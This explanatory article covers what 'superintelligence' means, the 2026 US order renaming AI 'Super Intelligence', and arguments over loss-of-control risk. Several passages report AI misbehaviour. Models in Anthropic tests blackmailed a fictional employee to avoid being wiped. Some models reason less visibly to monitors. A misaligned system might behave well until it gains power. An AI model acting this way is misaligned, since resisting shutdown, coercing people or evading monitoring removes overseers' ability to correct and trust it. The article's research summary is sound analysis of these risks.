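# Superintelligence as a Policy Goal: Official Language and the Risks of Advanced AI

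## What "superintelligence" means and how policy uses the word

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as a question about the distant future. Since 2025 the word has also been in regular use in business and government, as companies say they intend to build superintelligence and legislators propose to ban it. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the US executive branch's name for all AI. Spelling helps to distinguish the meanings, because the technology industry typically writes one word, while the official American term is two capitalised words (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion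 among federal agencies*).

An official who promises superintelligence may mean a chatbot that a government office already uses, or a machine that nobody has built and that some researchers think nobody could control. The ambiguity matters in practice because a rule written for the chatbot would be of little use for the machine.

### From Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to Bostrom's definition

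Concern about machines smarter than people is almost as old as the computer. In 1951, as Wilks (2019) recounts, Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people could still switch such a machine off, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces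 more capable AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (passage reproduced on the reading site Bookmate).

Good wanted the machine built, although that condition makes the passage sound like a warning. Organism.earth quotes him as saying, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In 1965, his work already expressed both the hope and the fear that now divide policymakers.

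The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern word its standard meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea to a wide public, similarly describes an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest".

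By this standard, a superintelligence must far outperform the best people in practically every field. Matching an average adult is not enough, and neither is being slightly ahead of the leading expert. A machine that only plays chess or only proves theorems does not qualify.

The definition is otherwise permissive. The 1998 paper left open what a superintelligence would consist of (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community do not count, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and are worse than one human brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

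The definition also doesn't specify what the system would aim at or whether people could restrain it. The case that such a system would be dangerous is a separate argument, which someone can reject while accepting the definition. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the 2014 book, Brundage (2015) summarised the argument that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic unless the system is designed with great care.

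### AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Artificial intelligence" is a broad term. US law applies it to any machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition requires no particular level of ability, and it covers spam filters and programs that score loan applications.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel used the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter sets a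 higher bar, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set a much lower one, arguing in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks.

Some researchers would like to drop the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, question whether human intelligence is general, and so whether "everything a human can do" describes generality. They propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and that fills gaps where people have no skill.

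*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. According to the report, current models already exceed humans in many respects, so the first system to reach the human median everywhere else will be far above it in some areas.

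### Above human at one task, many tasks or all of them

"Above human" is therefore an incomplete description unless the task is specified. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised a scale that grades performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks over which the system performs at that level. The examples below come from the paper, and its ratings date from 2023.

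| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
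| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 (this cell is superintelligence) |

The bottom row matters most here. Stockfish plays chess and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person. Both were superhuman in 2023, but neither was close to superintelligence because each does only one kind of task. To reach the last cell, a system would have to outperform everyone on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's rating depends on the minimum level it achieves across most tasks, so a few exceptional results do not raise it.

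The scale also shows how much definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues place the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at level 1 and OpenAI's charter definition at level 4.

The table is poorly suited to systems that are superhuman at many tasks and ordinary at the rest. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scale makes generality a yes-or-no property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Their objection has grown more relevant since 2023, because this mix of abilities fairly describes the strongest current models.

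Definitions also differ at the top of the scale. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every individual, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform organisations. Their superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever pass the test. Bostrom ruled out the scientific community as a superintelligence, but under this definition it is roughly what a superintelligence must outperform. A machine better than each living expert in every field, but weaker than a whole research field working together, would meet the Level 5 standard but not Genewein and colleagues', although both come from Google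 DeepMind.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms and wages, distinguishes "supercompetent" from "superintelligent" AI. A supercompetent AI is more competent than every human in every productive domain. A superintelligent AI must meet a higher standard and dominate the full range of human capabilities, which in the model include coordination as well as competence. An AI could therefore beat every specialist at the specialist's own work and still be worse than the best people at organising others.

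### Where AI stands in December 2026

In some fields, AI now matches or exceeds the best work of human experts, and Genewein and colleagues list several examples. OpenAI's systems produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Runs like these are still expensive, but Genewein and colleagues expect their cost to fall steeply.

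The same technology has weaknesses that would be surprising in a person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on ten equally weighted components of human cognition, drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this test and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but poorly at storing long-term memories and at speed. These scores are out of date, since stronger models have followed GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But abilities are still uneven. Genewein and colleagues concluded in 2026 that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

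This is why informed people disagree about whether the word already applies to current systems. Those impressed by depth, such as a proof that no mathematician had found, may feel that "artificial intelligence" is too weak a term, while those who insist on breadth will answer that a system with poor long-term memory does not lead in "practically every field". ChatGPT alone has been classified in at least three ways. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts count it as narrow AI, Morris and colleagues rated its 2023 version "Emerging AGI", and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered that year's models to be AGI already. As of December 2026, no system is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition or by either of the Google DeepMind scales.

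### Three uses of the word in policy

Politicians and executives seldom say which definition they have in mind, but most of what they say falls under one of three uses.

"Superintelligence" can refer to technology that already exists. Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes spam filters.

It can be a goal. Microsoft's own name for what it is working towards is "Humanist Superintelligence".

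Policymakers can also use "superintelligence" to mean a danger threshold that developers must not cross. Giella reports that in early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Microsoft and Sanders use "superintelligence" to mean roughly the same kind of machine, one that does not exist yet, but they disagree about whether anybody should build it. The White House uses the word to mean something else. Sanders's proposal would seem to ban all AI if it were read using the official American definition.

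Speakers also switch between uses of the word. Giella quotes Trump praising "super intelligence" as a more accurate term than "artificial" intelligence, then remarking that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care is necessary. Trump first treats the term as a name for present technology, then hints at a threshold without saying where it lies.

It is debatable whether superintelligence is the right threshold for policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against tying policy to a general level of ability such as AGI. AI acquires skills unevenly and may master calculus before it can drive a car, so there will be no clear point at which it becomes general. A system could also threaten national security long before then. The paper proposes basing policy instead on three specific abilities, which are highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous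 AI research and development. The same reasoning applies more strongly to superintelligence, which requires even broader ability. A government that waited for a system to lead in every field might act too late to deal with one that led only in virology.

### Four questions to ask of any policy

Because the word settles so little, it helps to put the same four questions to every order, pledge, plan or bill that contains it.

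The possible meanings of "superintelligence" include all of today's AI, a machine better than any individual, and a machine better than an entire research field. Only the first of these exists, so whether a policy applies to anything now depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

People who define superintelligence the same way can still want opposite policies. Governments and companies have proposed promoting it, building it, reaching it before a rival does, slowing or capping its development, and prohibiting it.

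Policy uses of the word differ in what duties they create and for whom. A declared ambition may not oblige anyone to do anything. The renaming order binds federal agencies, but only in how they word their letters, reports and websites. A ban would place a much heavier duty on developers, who would need to know in advance which systems it covered.

The job of checking whether a system is superintelligent could fall to its developer, an auditor the developer hires, a regulator, a court or no one. Whoever does it needs a way to measure, and even the better scales are of limited help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assessed Google DeepMind's levels and found that the laboratory had documented them publicly, but that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any later revision all remained linked to the laboratory. The paper treats this as a fact about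 governance and does not allege bad faith. But if a legislature adopted level 5 as the line that no company may cross, Google DeepMind would help decide where that line was while being subject to the ban itself.

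## Why researchers expect danger from superintelligence, and what sceptics answer

A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would be much less worrying if it reliably did what people intended. Researchers who expect danger from superintelligence think that nobody yet knows how to ensure that it would, and that the first serious failure might be permanent. They most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

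Bostrom laid out most of the argument in his 2014 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated it most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### How the argument for loss of control works

The argument starts from the claim that a system's ability does not determine its aims. An aim here is the outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, and it requires no feelings. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine that devotes superhuman ability to making paperclips. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which won't start trying to win as it gets smarter, even after it has learned what people mean by "good". The thesis only concerns what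 is possible, and Carlsmith notes that ability and aims could still be strongly correlated in practice.

Money, computing power and influence will usually help a system achieve its aim, whatever that is, and being switched off will usually prevent it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It doesn't require malice or a survival instinct, as one of Anthropic's fictional tests illustrates. The test gave a model the goal of serving American interests, then let it discover that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the kind of reasoning that led models to blackmail him: "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". In that reasoning, staying switched on mattered only as a means to the assigned goal. Carlsmith thinks this makes AI unlike other hazardous technology, since nuclear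 contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

These two claims are a reason for concern because developers cannot choose a system's aims precisely. They train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, a process that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to growing something rather than crafting it. The pair also draw an analogy with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. A trained system might likewise pursue something that went along with high scores in training but later does not. The result would be misalignment, the pursuit of aims that developers or users did not intend. Good behaviour in tests can't rule this out, because a system might behave well only while that serves its aims.

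Developers fix ordinary software by finding the fault and issuing a correction, but that may not work on a system better than its overseers at planning, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well long after its release, for as long as the risk of detection outweighed the likely gain from an open bid for power. Recursive self-improvement would make correction harder, since people would have less time to learn from small failures before facing large ones. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of this process.

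People who cite this argument often overlook how much its proponents disagree about the danger. Bostrom thought that careful design might avert catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

The closest thing to an official scientific assessment is much more restrained. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. It concluded that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The report treats the risk as worth studying, does not predict disaster and, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,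 Risks, and Safeguards*, makes no specific policy recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

### Dangers that need no misaligned AI

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to cause harm, even if the system is not superintelligent. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, Fattahi (2026) cites two findings on misuse: 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, and AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions.

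A second danger is that a few people use AI to take power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to replace those people would remove this check on tyranny. Better alignment could increase the danger, because a perfectly obedient system would obey someone trying to seize power.

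People might also give up control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation. If organisations hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, that need shrinks, and people's influence may shrink with it. The international report lists threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk of AI, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

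A safety rule that covered only misaligned systems would miss these dangers. Most estimates of "AI risk", including the one that follows, also omit them.

### A worked example: Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much of the research on AI risk, estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

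The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they represent fairly accurately how power over people would affect those plans. A system could have all three properties without being superintelligent, so the danger could arrive before superintelligence does.

Each percentage below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is what allows Carlsmith to multiply them.

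| Premise | Estimate | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | A personal forecast of AI progress, which readers may replace with their own |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks, though collections of specialised tools might do instead |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Developers select for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control aims, but testing may expose many problems |
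| 4. Harmful deployment: some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Less responsible developers will take the risk and put pressure on others, but smaller failures may prompt a response first |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing everything |
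| 6. Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very likely, though Carlsmith had not thought about this premise much |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Now suppose that a government makes it a national goal to build such systems, and succeeds. The systems are then feasible, and somebody had strong reasons to build them, so the first two premises rise to 100%:

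1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10%.

The risk nearly doubles although alignment has become no harder. In the original calculation, much of the safety came from the possibility that nobody would build the systems at all, and the successful goal removes it. Halving the third premise, from 40% to 20%, brings the total back to about 5%:

1 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.049.

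A country that built these systems would therefore have to make a great deal of progress on alignment just to return to the original level of risk.

This illustration is not a forecast, because it holds the later premises fixed and a real national programme would probably change them. A careful programme might lower the chance of harmful deployment, while a rushed one might raise it, since Carlsmith's reasons for that premise include pressure to keep up with less responsible developers. A government might also reach its goal with specialised tools that make no plans of their own, in which case the second premise would be false.

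Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as rough. Using low values for every premise gives about 1%, while using high values gives about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the result downwards, because people are reluctant to assign any premise a very high probability. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound.

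In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only a new total, so the calculations above use the 2021 figures for each premise. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a new role helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The role involves working on the alignment problem at a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

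### Do alignment methods hold up?

Research can do most about the third premise, and the evidence on it from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas like the one involving Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%.

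The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this data worked as well as roughly 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's "constitution" (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

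This is real progress, because the improvement carried over to situations that the training had not covered. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour on the tests without reducing it on separate audits, so a developer who trains this way can fail to see a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

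In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on the documents. The method gives developers a useful new tool, but the result also supports one step of the argument for danger, because it shows that examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what a model will do in other situations.

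Perhaps AI can do the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures can be measured with public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from problems that are hard to supervise, where human judges could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Aligning a superintelligence would be hard to supervise in this way.

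Models are also getting harder to monitor. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

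Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, no longer concentrates on a long-term effort to understand their mechanisms fully. As of December 2026, it puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith described in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions don't prove that full understanding is impossible, but policymakers should not count on having it before much more capable systems arrive.

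In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who writes as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that people can still check. Even these models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes that year's incidents with real computer systems partly to alignment failures. Kutasov and colleagues write that the problem of aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

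### The sceptics' case

The most developed reply comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI could transform society as electricity did, but they reject the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent actor that people must contain.

They distinguish ability from power, which they define as the capacity to change one's environment. People are powerful because of their tools and institutions as well as their brains. An AI system has little power until someone gives it a bank account, a password or control of a factory. Society can therefore let abilities grow while limiting what systems may do with them, using familiar methods such as restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and fail-safes. Carlsmith concedes part of this point in response to writers who argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees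 because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to rely on it are separate stages, and the last can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, no one would put the paperclip machine in charge of a factory, because a system that misread instructions so badly would already have failed at many smaller jobs.

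They also doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at everything that matters. Forecasting elections, for example, is hard mainly because the world is unpredictable, so more intelligence may not help much. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than confine AI to a few developers, because that restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

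Past experience partly supports the sceptics. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, that nuclear weapons spread less than one might have predicted in 1950, and that societies have largely refrained from human cloning. Alarming AI failures could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements well before a catastrophe.

Those who expect danger reply that people may hand over power themselves. Carlsmith describes how a misaligned system could gain influence peacefully by providing valuable services, and could pay or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. Competition would encourage this. If checking every decision is slow and expensive, a company that insists on it may lose business to one that does not. Slow adoption gives people time to notice failures, but it helps less if systems behave well until they have a lot of power.

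AI companies are also an exception to slow adoption, because they can use their own models in research without waiting for hospitals or courts to trust them. Conitzer observes that they are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a better model in a laboratory still has to be adopted outside it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether organisations will keep meaningful control when giving it up is profitable, and no benchmark of AI ability can settle that.

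Another objection is that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. LeCun and co-authors raise a similar doubt when they question whether human intelligence is general.

Carlsmith answers that things can be compared even when they differ in many ways. A mansion, for example, can be a better place to live than a shack. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. The human brain is also not an obvious upper limit. It has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. Speed does not guarantee insight, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that nothing could think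 better than people do.

The argument for danger only requires systems that excel at tasks that bring power, so it doesn't depend on intelligence having a single scale. The objection that no such scale exists is a bigger problem for laws that must define where superintelligence begins.

### What researchers say about the odds

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Those answers are now three years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

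*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This shows that concern extends beyond a small group of campaigners. However, a policy preference does not show how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of unemployment or fraud.

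*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about whether recursive improvement is possible, when it might happen and how risky it would be.

Some researchers have become much more outspoken. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That month Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The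 Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

Several of these figures are close to 10%, as is Carlsmith's revised estimate, but they are judgements by people who know the same arguments and in some cases work for the same company, rather than independent measurements. Carlsmith gave a similar warning about the 2021 estimate, noting that the friends and colleagues who discussed the subject most were "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

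## The US order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence"

Since 29 September 2026, Executive Order 14434 (the renaming order) has instructed US federal agencies to call all AI systems "Super Intelligence". Researchers who debate the risk of catastrophe use "superintelligence" for a machine that nobody has built. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to act within the law, but it cannot change a statute.

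Executive Order 14434 renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI) but does not change its legal definition, so the order's legal effect is modest. The order's wider effect depends on whether people understand the name as a new label for familiar software or as a claim about what that software can do.

### From a speech to an order in a week

Trump introduced the name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump then asked followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of the more than 50,000 votes, 65% favoured "super intelligence".

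The Truth Social poll had only those two options, so nobody could vote to keep "artificial intelligence". It shows which replacement Trump's followers liked better, but provides little evidence of whether Americans wanted a new name. When the polling company YouGov compared the old name with the new one, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026).

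Less than four months before the renaming, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that opens by praising American leadership in "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The renaming came hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that executives also signed a separate accord that day. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the renaming order on 2 October at volume 91, page 63129.

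### The administration's reasons and its critics' replies

Trump's reason is that "artificial" suggests something fake. "It is not fake. It's actually amazing," he said, as quoted in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made the same complaint about the word on Fox News. "Artificial" can mean fake, as in an artificial flower, but computer scientists have long used it to mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. The term "artificial intelligence" goes back to John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

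The order justifies the new name by what the technology can do. In the passage Giella quotes, it says that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use, and that frontier systems not only "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" but also "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and most other fields. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), similarly objects that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

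That objection is historically fair, because the Dartmouth proposal did speak of simulating intelligence. The claim about what people envisioned is weaker. McCarthy and his co-authors hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, and ten years later Good described a machine that would surpass all human intellectual activity, which no current system does.

A bigger problem is that these reasons apply to only some of the systems the order renames. Frontier models have produced work beyond that of human experts in some fields, so someone could reasonably want a grander word for them. But the order also uses that word for programs that sort mail or score loan applications.

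The name also has a competitive purpose. Trump has called the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence", and Mills reads the order as presenting the technology as a national asset instead of a neutral technical category. Competition is a coherent reason for a government to choose a flattering name, but it has no bearing on whether the name is accurate.

The most common criticism is that the order gives current AI products a name that already referred to a hypothetical future system. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded that AI exceeding human thinking in nearly every field "doesn't yet exist", and described current systems as "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and inept at others.

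Chris Lehane of OpenAI offered a partial defence, telling CNN that the definition of the word is "subjective". Established definitions do differ on how far a system must surpass people, such as whether it must outperform every individual or a whole research field, but none would include a spam filter.

Other critics are more concerned about what the new name might distract from. Liam Lafferty, a software company founder whom Mills cites, argued that it risks turning a governance problem into a branding exercise and drawing attention away from accountability, privacy and security. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The news site Axios described an attempt to "shed AI's toxic branding". Public opinion gave the administration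 a motive to rebrand AI, as Novaknown cites a poll in which 68% of respondents backed a bill to slow it down.

Novaknown also argues that the renaming helps companies that need investors to keep paying for data centres, because the government is using the name of their goal for products they already sell. It notes that Trump's accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of shares in Meta, one of those companies, on 21 August. The purchase raises a fair question about conflicts of interest, but it isn't evidence of why Trump signed the order.

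### What the order requires of agencies

Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's central instruction from the Federal Register. The executive branch must replace both the old name and its abbreviation with the new ones, and it "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

An agency can follow the instruction to use the new name by editing its documents. The instruction to ignore the old name is harder to interpret. An official who receives a letter about "AI" must presumably still answer it, and one who cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act has to use its name. The order itself mentions artificial intelligence to define SI. In practice, the second instruction probably adds little to the first.

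In its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the Washington law firm Wiley (2026) says the new terms apply to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Agencies must comply to the "maximum extent permitted by law", a standard qualification that exempts them where a statute requires other wording.

The change applies to future documents. It doesn't alter existing statutes, regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or technical documents. A company that signed a federal contract for "AI services" in August doesn't need a new one, but if the agency writes to the company about the contract in November, the letter should refer to SI.

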